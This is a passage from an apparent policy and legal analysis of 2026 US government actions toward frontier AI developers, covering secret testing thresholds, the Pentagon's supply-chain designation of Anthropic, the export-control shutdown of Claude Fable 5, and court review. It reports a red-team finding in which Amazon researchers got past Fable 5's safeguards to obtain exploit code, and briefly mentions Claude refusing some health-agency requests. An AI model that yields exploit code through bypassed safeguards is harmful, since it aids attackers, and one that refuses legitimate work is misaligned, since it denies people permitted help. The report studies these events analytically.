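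These are strong reasons to keep test questions and recent results secret, but much weaker reasons to keep secret the standard that models are tested against. A university keeps its exam questions secret until the day, but students know the syllabus, the pass mark and who will grade them. Similarly, officials could publish a rule that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and this wouldn't reveal any test questions. They could also publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge it. The order says the process for measuring hacking ability will be classified. As Axios notes, it doesn't require officials to publish the rest of the framework, so they chose to keep the rest secret.

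Whether the government should disclose the exact threshold is a harder question. A developer that knew it might design a model to fall just below it. But after asking the government about several models, a large developer will have a fair idea of the threshold anyway, while a smaller company or a university researcher won't. Secrecy is therefore least effective against the companies with the most reason to evade the threshold.

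Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem with the security of model weights, because full disclosure would help thieves. They noted that at least one company had met each of their three criteria for that area using public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. The same reasoning applies to governments. Britain's published memoranda with developers cover access and cooperation without describing any test. The American government could at least publish the equivalent parts of its own agreements and of a seven-page framework that it has already discussed with many of the affected companies.

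## Pressure on developers in 2026: two actions against Anthropic

The US government took two actions against Anthropic in 2026, each after the company turned down something officials wanted. Both became public in unusual detail because people on each side talked to journalists. Anthropic had not refused to let the government test a model in either case, so the disputes are better evidence of how officials treat a developer that resists them than of what happens to one that declines a test.

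### The contract with the Defense Department

Anthropic was already supplying its models to the Defense Department, which wanted a new contract that would let it use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using them to control autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance inside the United States. When they couldn't agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), no American business had received that label before. The designation barred the armed forces from using the models, and defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

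Each side had a defensible position on the contract. Armed forces can't easily plan around a supplier's opinion of which lawful operations are acceptable, and in a democracy elected officials are supposed to decide that. But a company may decline to sell its product for uses it thinks are wrong, and Anthropic evidently thought the word "lawful" allowed too much.

The government's response is harder to defend than its position. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. The order to agencies mostly amounted to that, although it also covered departments that had no dispute with Anthropic. The designation went further by interfering with the company's sales to other businesses. In terms of the bargaining model, Anthropic now lost part of its private market as well as a contract by refusing.

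Officials had disliked Anthropic for some time. David Sacks had called the company "woke", and in October 2025 he accused it of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would suit it. But the government sought unrestricted use from other companies too. Around the same time, it proposed similar terms for all the AI it buys, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, as Conner pointed out in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

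Anthropic's testing agreement survived both actions. In April the company worked with national security agencies on the release of Mythos, and in May NIST announced that it had renegotiated the agreement. One part of the government was examining Anthropic's unreleased models while another treated the company as a danger to military supply chains. The agreement's survival is an encouraging sign of durability, though Anthropic also had a new reason to stay on good terms with the officials still willing to work with it.

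### How Fable 5 went offline

The June dispute grew partly out of an argument over trusted partners. In April Anthropic gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could repair their own software, and then to about 40 more after consulting security agencies. Later it sent the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, report that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Trust still suffered, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the next model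 came out.

On June 9 Anthropic released that model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they hadn't objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. A lack of objection would not amount to approval, and no official was formally responsible for approving anything. A written record of the test and its result would have settled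 the question.

Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

The two sides describe Friday differently. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that someone on the White House side told Politico export controls were "a last resort". An Anthropic source says the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. The formal letter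 came about four hours later. By this account, the government set the 90-minute deadline by phone, though some later summaries treat it as a term of the letter.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, its means of notifying a single company that a named export now needs a licence. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

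Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

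The restriction fit the flaw poorly. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the restriction would have let an American criminal keep using Amazon's technique and cut off a Canadian engineer from the model. The letter makes more sense as a way to get both models offline, which officials had been trying to do since the morning.

### How serious the flaw was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic mentioned only "minor" vulnerabilities that were already known. It acknowledged the exploit code in a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which also described tests of other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write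 the exploit, even its own small and much less capable Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions. But Amazon wouldn't discuss the report, so outsiders have mostly heard the evidence from Anthropic's side.

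Officials complained partly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. It is reasonable to expect a company to pause access for a day or two while someone checks an alarming report, but much less reasonable to expect it to do so within 90 minutes and without seeing the evidence, if that is what happened.

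Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that the two sides also seem to have disagreed about what makes a model dangerous. Anthropic asked whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. Officials may have asked only whether it had a dangerous ability, whatever other models could do. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the officials' approach too easily, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and by the time anyone proves that a model adds something new, it may be too late. But nearly every frontier model would fail the officials' test. Nobody had published a standard linking CAISI's findings to specific restrictions, so Anthropic couldn't have known in advance which test its model had to pass.

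### The way back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the first talks ended in an impasse on Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to a second letter, and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off the market, so the version with weaker safeguards came back first, though only for users officials had approved.

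Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts but also refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the shutdown. A report from CAISI would be better evidence, but officials had told the centre that month to stop publishing.

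Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 18 days offline. If a model earned its revenue evenly over four months, 18 days would account for about 15% of it. Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that the department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. The letter included no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

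Anthropic also promised the government more testing. It offered earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work, but testers probably ended up with better access than before the dispute, which is good for safety. The drawback is that the company made its promises while officials controlled whether it could sell its best product. The threat of renewed controls may also help explain why Anthropic appears to have gone along with the White House's September request about British testers.

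### Who checked the decision

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In July he told a House committee that the June restrictions had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but the bureau doesn't need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026).

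Kessler also denied that the decision had rested on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. This is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI had little influence on the decision. Any evaluation of Amazon's finding must also have been quick, since officials learned of it on Thursday and wanted the models down by Friday afternoon, though they could have drawn on earlier studies of Mythos.

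Lutnick had relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence, which provides for letters of this kind. The other, which the department had apparently never used before, is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. House members had asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether officials had followed the interagency and public-notice process attached to that second power, but Kessler's reported answer dealt only with letters.

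Mayer Brown also points out that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the restrictions. Anthropic negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer suggested to clients that this may have got the company a faster and better result than a lawsuit.

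### Requests to other developers

Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and planned to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had planned a general launch, but on June 26 it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

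Officials were not simply looking for ways to hurt Anthropic, since they also made a request to OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House. Anthropic received an order, but only after it had refused a request. OpenAI had the advantage of having seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

By early July officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the developers, according to Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. The September request about British testers concerned who could examine a model, not when customers could buy it. No similar request to Google, Meta or xAI appears to have become public by early December, though officials may have made some by phone that nobody disclosed. Not every delay comes from the government. In November Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage of building a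 model, for its next model until at least January because of its own safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

### Approval process or security measure

Dean Ball, the co-author of *Kicking the Tires*, had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and contributed to its AI Action Plan. In the June essay *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that on paper Anthropic had every reason to think it could release Fable 5. Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any licensing requirement, and the voluntary framework didn't exist yet. Sacks had even praised OpenAI for widely releasing GPT-5.5, which he considered about as capable as Mythos. Ball thought that in practice every frontier developer now needed "an explicit green light from the government".

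Ball made the argument more fully in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* on June 26, the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. Ball argued that the order claimed to create voluntary testing but had really created an involuntary approval process that nobody, including the administration, knew how to pass. Developers recover much of a model's enormous training cost in its first few months on sale, so each week of waiting is expensive. Ball had a stake in the matter, having disclosed a future job at OpenAI. Ball called the government's security concerns serious and legitimate, but objected to the lack of rules and proposed a law under which private auditors would check the developers.

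One of Ball's predictions, that officials would refuse every request to release a model to the general public until a safety standard existed, was wrong. Officials let Fable 5 return five days later and cleared GPT-5.6 the following week, before finishing their framework. The process is less strict than Ball feared, but a developer that waits for clearance is still going through an approval process.

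Officials' own words are stronger evidence for Ball's view. One official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler, whose bureau would carry out any limits, openly described regulation by threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't use the route in the June order.

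Alternatively, Lutnick may have used a separate legal power, unrelated to the testing framework, against a real danger. The order's disclaimer of licensing did not limit other powers, so the letter didn't contradict it. The NSA was worried about who was getting Mythos before anyone at Amazon tested Fable 5. Mayer Brown doubted much of the legal reasoning but accepted that the risk of foreign military use had a factual basis. By Anthropic's account, officials had already tested the model, so they weren't punishing the company for skipping a test. They also lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, though they could have kept them in place if they had only wanted to hurt the company.

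On the public evidence, security worries probably explain why officials acted on June 12, though hostility may have made them act faster and more harshly. Ball is more convincing about what followed. The emergency order against one product did not have to affect the whole industry, but it began to work like an industry-wide approval process when OpenAI held back a launch at officials' request and Kessler cited the episode as a warning. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, expects such interventions to become more common. Its *AISN #75* notes that a government willing to block models with hacking skills could also stop companies from fully automating AI development. Some people would welcome that, which is a reason to judge the process separately from its decisions so far.

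Taking part in the testing agreements didn't protect Anthropic, so developers have less reason to think that a good test result will keep a product on sale. But staying out now looks even riskier, so companies will probably keep sending models to the government, some of them mainly out of fear.

### Routes to abuse

The events of 2026 make it possible to separate what officials and companies have done from what they only could do.

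| Route | Documented | Possible, but not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Retaliation** | Stop-use order and designation after a contract dispute | Punishment over a test result |
| **Favoured partners** | Officials approve who gets some models early | Choices made for party or business reasons |
| **Leaks** | Details of a confidential partner list reached the press | Testers or officials pass technical secrets to a rival |
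| **Other state uses** | The Pentagon demanded any lawful use of models it buys | Agencies use copies supplied for testing to spy or hack |
| **Badge of safety** | Anthropic cited the testers' unpublished opinion | A company presents a brief or failed test as clearance |

Retaliation is the best-supported explanation, but most of the evidence comes from the contract dispute. The Reuters report in Dawn says the government "retaliated" by blacklisting Anthropic. The motive for the June letter is less clear. "They screwed us," an administration official said of the company in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which traced the shutdown partly to personality clashes. Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, rather than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had criticised. Officials' anger at the company doesn't mean they were wrong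 to worry about its product. A clearer test of motive would be how they treat a friendlier developer whose model has a similar flaw after release. GPT-5.6 wasn't such a case because officials intervened before its launch.

Officials have chosen who gets early access, but there is no public evidence that they have chosen corruptly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines an administration that approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model but lets a competitor in which the president's family has invested go ahead. Both examples are hypothetical, but such abuse would be hard to detect because the government doesn't publish its lists, and an organisation that Lutnick removed from the annex might never learn why.

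A company could also use officials against a competitor by reporting a genuine but minor flaw just after the competitor's launch and alarming them into acting. Sabotage is an unlikely explanation for Jassy's call because Amazon, though it sells AI services itself, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The names of the other five callers aren't public. An agreed severity scale would make this tactic harder. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the shutdown. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

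Nobody has publicly reported that a developer's technical secrets leaked from government testers, but information about customers has reached the press. The *Washington Post* learned how many organisations Anthropic had added to its Mythos list and that officials suspected one of them, though the source may have been in the government, at the company or elsewhere. Journalists also obtained copies of Lutnick's letters within days. A developer that quarrels with the government should probably assume that its partners' names will become public, even if its model stays secure.

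Testing could also give the government a tool it wants for other purposes. The NSA, which assesses models under the June order, also gathers foreign intelligence and could use a model with its safeguards off to break into foreign computers. The Pentagon dispute shows that part of the government objects to limits on how it uses the models it buys, and no known published term of the testing agreements limits what agencies may do with the copies they receive. Nothing public suggests that an agency has misused a copy. The government uses Mythos for its own security with Anthropic's cooperation, and HSF Kramer cites a report that Mythos found weaknesses in classified government systems. A developer could make misuse easier to notice by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers connect to it. This is difficult when the testing is in a classified facility.

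Companies have already used government testing to vouch for their products. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Two weeks later it reported CAISI's favourable opinion. Spencer Fane then told its clients that CAISI had "independently tested" the safeguards and presented the words "extraordinarily strong" as CAISI's view, although they came from a company announcement. The description may be accurate, but a developer is unlikely to quote testers who thought its safeguards were weak. As long as officials stop CAISI from publishing, the public will mostly hear its opinion of a company's safeguards when that opinion is favourable.

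## What courts can review

Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June export controls, but it went to court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. American courts can set aside an agency's decision only if they have the power to review that kind of decision and the challenger has a right to sue. Court review can therefore help a company that officials have pushed too hard, but it does very little for a member of the public who thinks officials didn't test a dangerous model thoroughly enough.

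### What a challenger has to show

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets courts set aside agency action that is unlawful or that the agency can't reasonably explain. Before a court decides whether to set an action aside, the challenger has to show three things.

A challenger needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and a court order would probably relieve. If officials block a model's launch, the developer can point to lost sales. Someone who fears that an untested model will help hackers has a much harder time showing standing, because no attack has happened yet and a third party would have to carry it out.

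The agency's action must also be final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and the action determines someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. In that case, a wildlife agency had advised that a federal irrigation project endangered two species of fish. The agency running the project was technically free to ignore the advice, but it risked breaking the law on endangered species if it did, so the Supreme Court let the ranchers who stood to lose water challenge the advice.

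Finally, the judge needs law to apply. The APA excludes from judicial review decisions that Congress has left to an agency's discretion, and some statutes give officials so much discretion that a judge has no standard for reviewing their decisions.

Guidance usually fails the finality test because it doesn't formally bind anyone, but courts can look at how an agency uses it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), electricity companies challenged a document in which the EPA told state officials to demand more pollution monitoring than its regulations did. The EPA stated in the last paragraph that the document was only guidance and not final action. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, dismissed that paragraph as boilerplate. It held that a document is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies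 to believe they will lose their permits unless they comply. The EPA had in effect changed a rule without notice and comment, so the court threw out the guidance.

The same court was stricter with challengers in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), about EPA guidance on water pollution from coal mines. The mining industry felt strong pressure to follow the guidance, but state regulators and permit applicants could legally ignore it, so the court held that it was not a final action and could not be reviewed. For the same reason, courts probably could not review most of the pressure that Parrillo's interviewees described, such as the fear of a slow approval or an unfriendly examiner.

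### A request, a designation and a refusal

If a developer holds back a model for three weeks because an official phoned and asked it to, the lost revenue is a real injury, but the government will argue that the company chose to wait. The request is also unlikely to count as final agency action, because the developer could legally have refused. If the official works directly for the president, the APA may not apply at all, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency.

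Courts may be able to review an official's order even if it is informal. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated a post on X as final agency action. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had written that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and had added, "This decision is final." The government conceded that Hegseth had no power to order this and argued that he couldn't have meant it literally. Lin replied that if courts accepted this argument, they could never stop officials from exceeding their authority. The Pentagon could also enforce the post quietly, by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it.

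Lin's judgment also shows that court review can depend on an agency's records. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had issued orders to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model. Five more, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken steps toward doing the same, but their records didn't show a finished decision, so one of Anthropic's claims failed against them.

A covered-model designation under Executive Order 14409 would meet the first half of the *Bennett* test, because the NSA's director makes a definite decision. The second half is harder to meet, because the order lets a developer release a covered model whenever it likes. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to review an EPA report that classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. Tobacco companies complained that the report had led to smoking restrictions, but it had done so by persuading people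 and had no legal force.

The designation would be easier to challenge if officials attached consequences to it, such as excluding covered models from a tender. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's public listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin's judgment, the court found that the label hurt Hesai's reputation and automatically made it ineligible for certain contracts, and that these two effects together gave the company a constitutional right to notice and a chance to reply. A developer with a covered model might make the same argument, though a designation that stays secret can't do much harm to the developer's reputation.

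A judge would also struggle to find a standard for reviewing the NSA's decision. Section 5(c) of the order bars suits to enforce the order, and the threshold is classified. The developer could still argue that the decision was irrational, and the judge could read the threshold in private. But the judge would then have very little against which to check an expert opinion about hacking.

If the US testing centre declines to test a model, or stops after two days, a suit to compel testing would fail even if the plaintiff had standing. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to act only if it has failed to take a specific step that the law requires, and no statute requires the centre to test anything. Courts are even less able to review a developer's refusal to submit a model, because a private company's lawful choice isn't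 government action.

### When pressure becomes unconstitutional

A constitutional claim generally doesn't need a final agency action and can be brought against White House staff, so it is often the better way to challenge informal pressure. The main precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island state commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but it told distributors in its letters that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the list. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court sided with the publishers because the state was suppressing books through threats that it never had to justify to a judge.

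The court applied the same principle to financial regulation in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives from the London insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun organisations. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten legal action to punish or suppress its speech. To tell a threat from persuasion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

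Less than a month later, the court ruled 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies, that the two states and five users who sued had no standing. It therefore did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone.

Both sets of plaintiffs complained about pressure on someone else, so they had to connect what the official said to what that third party then did. The NRA could name the official, the meeting, the insurers and the business it lost. The court was also deciding only whether the NRA's case could go ahead, so it took these allegations as true. The social media case had reached a later stage where the users needed evidence, and theirs didn't tie a particular official's demand to the removal of a particular user's posts. The platforms had begun to restrict such posts before officials asked, and had their own reasons to continue. The users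 also wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that it was likely to happen again, whereas the NRA sought compensation for past harm.

When officials threaten a developer directly, its customers face this problem but the developer doesn't. A security researcher who can't get a model after a quiet phone call from the White House would have to prove that the call was the reason. That could be hard, because developers also hold models back out of caution, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos. UK AISI couldn't bring such a claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

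These cases protect speech, not business decisions in general. An official who tells a developer to postpone a launch or lose a contract may be acting much as Vullo allegedly did. But the developer has a First Amendment claim only if the official is punishing it for something it said, or if releasing a model is itself speech.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

No court appears to have decided whether releasing a frontier model is speech. The closest precedents come from a dispute over export controls in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to put strong encryption software online. Peter Junger, a law professor, sued for the right to post some. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what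 it expresses. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function.

By this reasoning, a research paper about a model is plainly speech. Publishing the model's weights is a harder case. Researchers learn from them, but nobody reads them directly, and most people download them to run the model. Selling access over the internet looks more like providing a service, although a developer can argue that it shapes a model's answers somewhat as an editor shapes a newspaper. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Even if a release counts as speech, a restriction based on a model's hacking ability would probably survive more easily than one based on the ideas it expresses.

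A developer has a weaker free speech claim for withholding a model than for publicly explaining why. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), some law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the armed forces' policy on gay people. The Supreme Court treated this as conduct rather than speech, because an observer would not have understood the message unless the schools explained it. A developer that refuses to give testers a model is probably not speaking either, but it is speaking when it tells a newspaper why. Officials may respond to the refusal within the limits of the law, but they may not punish the developer for the interview. A company in a dispute with the government often does both in the same week, and a court then has to decide which one the officials were responding to.

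### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's contract terms and publicly criticised them at about the same time. Two courts then disagreed about whether the government had acted because of the rejection or the criticism.

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, 2026, because Hegseth had used two laws. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows a company to challenge its exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit and within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The other law, section 3252, is an older one on military purchasing, and Anthropic could challenge its designation under that law in an ordinary federal court.

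The courts disagreed from the start. Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to MeriTalk, the D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would have meant judges managing military purchases during a conflict. The table compares the final rulings of the California court and the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

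| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law Hegseth used** | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain act |
| **Who can pose a risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Does Anthropic's conduct qualify?** | No, the law covers covert sabotage or subversion | Yes, and the company's motive is irrelevant |
| **Why the government acted** | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
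| **Notice after the decision** | Too late | Soon enough |
| **Outcome** | Designation set aside | Exclusion stays in force |

To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could then respond that it would have done the same anyway. Lin found direct evidence that the statements had motivated the government in the Pentagon's four-page justification. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael had been negotiating the contract, and the department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary, not to him. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Days before the designation, Hegseth had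 threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but removed the penalties that went beyond what an ordinary customer could choose to do. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling every agency to drop the company, though the agencies still had to follow the law in carrying out that instruction.

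The D.C. Circuit panel ruled for the government by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority thought Anthropic met this definition by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company pointed out that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority answered that Anthropic can still shape each new version, and that the armed forces can't keep using an old one forever.

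The judges also interpreted the same events differently. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and an Anthropic executive had questioned the model's use in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit thought these episodes gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. According to Lin, the health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic's chief executive had also told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company did not object to the operation.

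The rulings conflict less on the definition of risk than on speech. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the government had much the same motives under both laws. Lin had stronger evidence about the public punishment, including Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to explain by a refusal to accept contract terms.

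The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect every developer with a testing agreement. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and government testers help make those refusals harder to get around. If building in such refusals counts as manipulation, an official who dislikes a developer's safeguards has already met part of the legal test for excluding it, but must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA, the technology industry's trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*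 (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one. By November 20 the court had not decided whether to do so. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling. On the latest reports, Anthropic enters December 2026 free of one designation and still subject to the other, with years of appeals possible in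 both cases.

### What remains against export controls

The June letter that took Fable 5 off the market would have been harder to challenge in court than the Pentagon's designation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the APA, including its notice-and-comment and judicial-review provisions. A company can't ask a judge to set aside a control just because the Commerce Department ignored evidence or explained its decision poorly.

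A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal power, but it has to show that they plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried this after the Commerce Department restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in 2022. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

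Anthropic would have had two plausible arguments, one about the consultation steps attached to the emerging-technologies power and one about the department's old advice on cloud software. The department would have had to explain why it had departed from that advice under ordinary review, but under the stricter test an unexplained change is not enough to overturn the letter, and Anthropic would have had to prove that the statute clearly forbade it. Officials had also cited a second legal power, so a judge might have upheld the letter even if they had used the first improperly.

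Constitutional claims also remain available, because courts don't read a statute as barring them unless Congress says so very clearly. Anthropic could have argued that it deserved notice and an explanation, or that officials were punishing its public statements. The reported 90-minute deadline would have helped the first argument. The government could have answered the second by citing Amazon's finding as a reason unrelated to speech.

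A company can also ignore the control and defend itself when the government seeks a penalty. Congress preserved a hearing for civil penalties. But a deliberate violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would challenge a letter this way.

### Why a company might not sue

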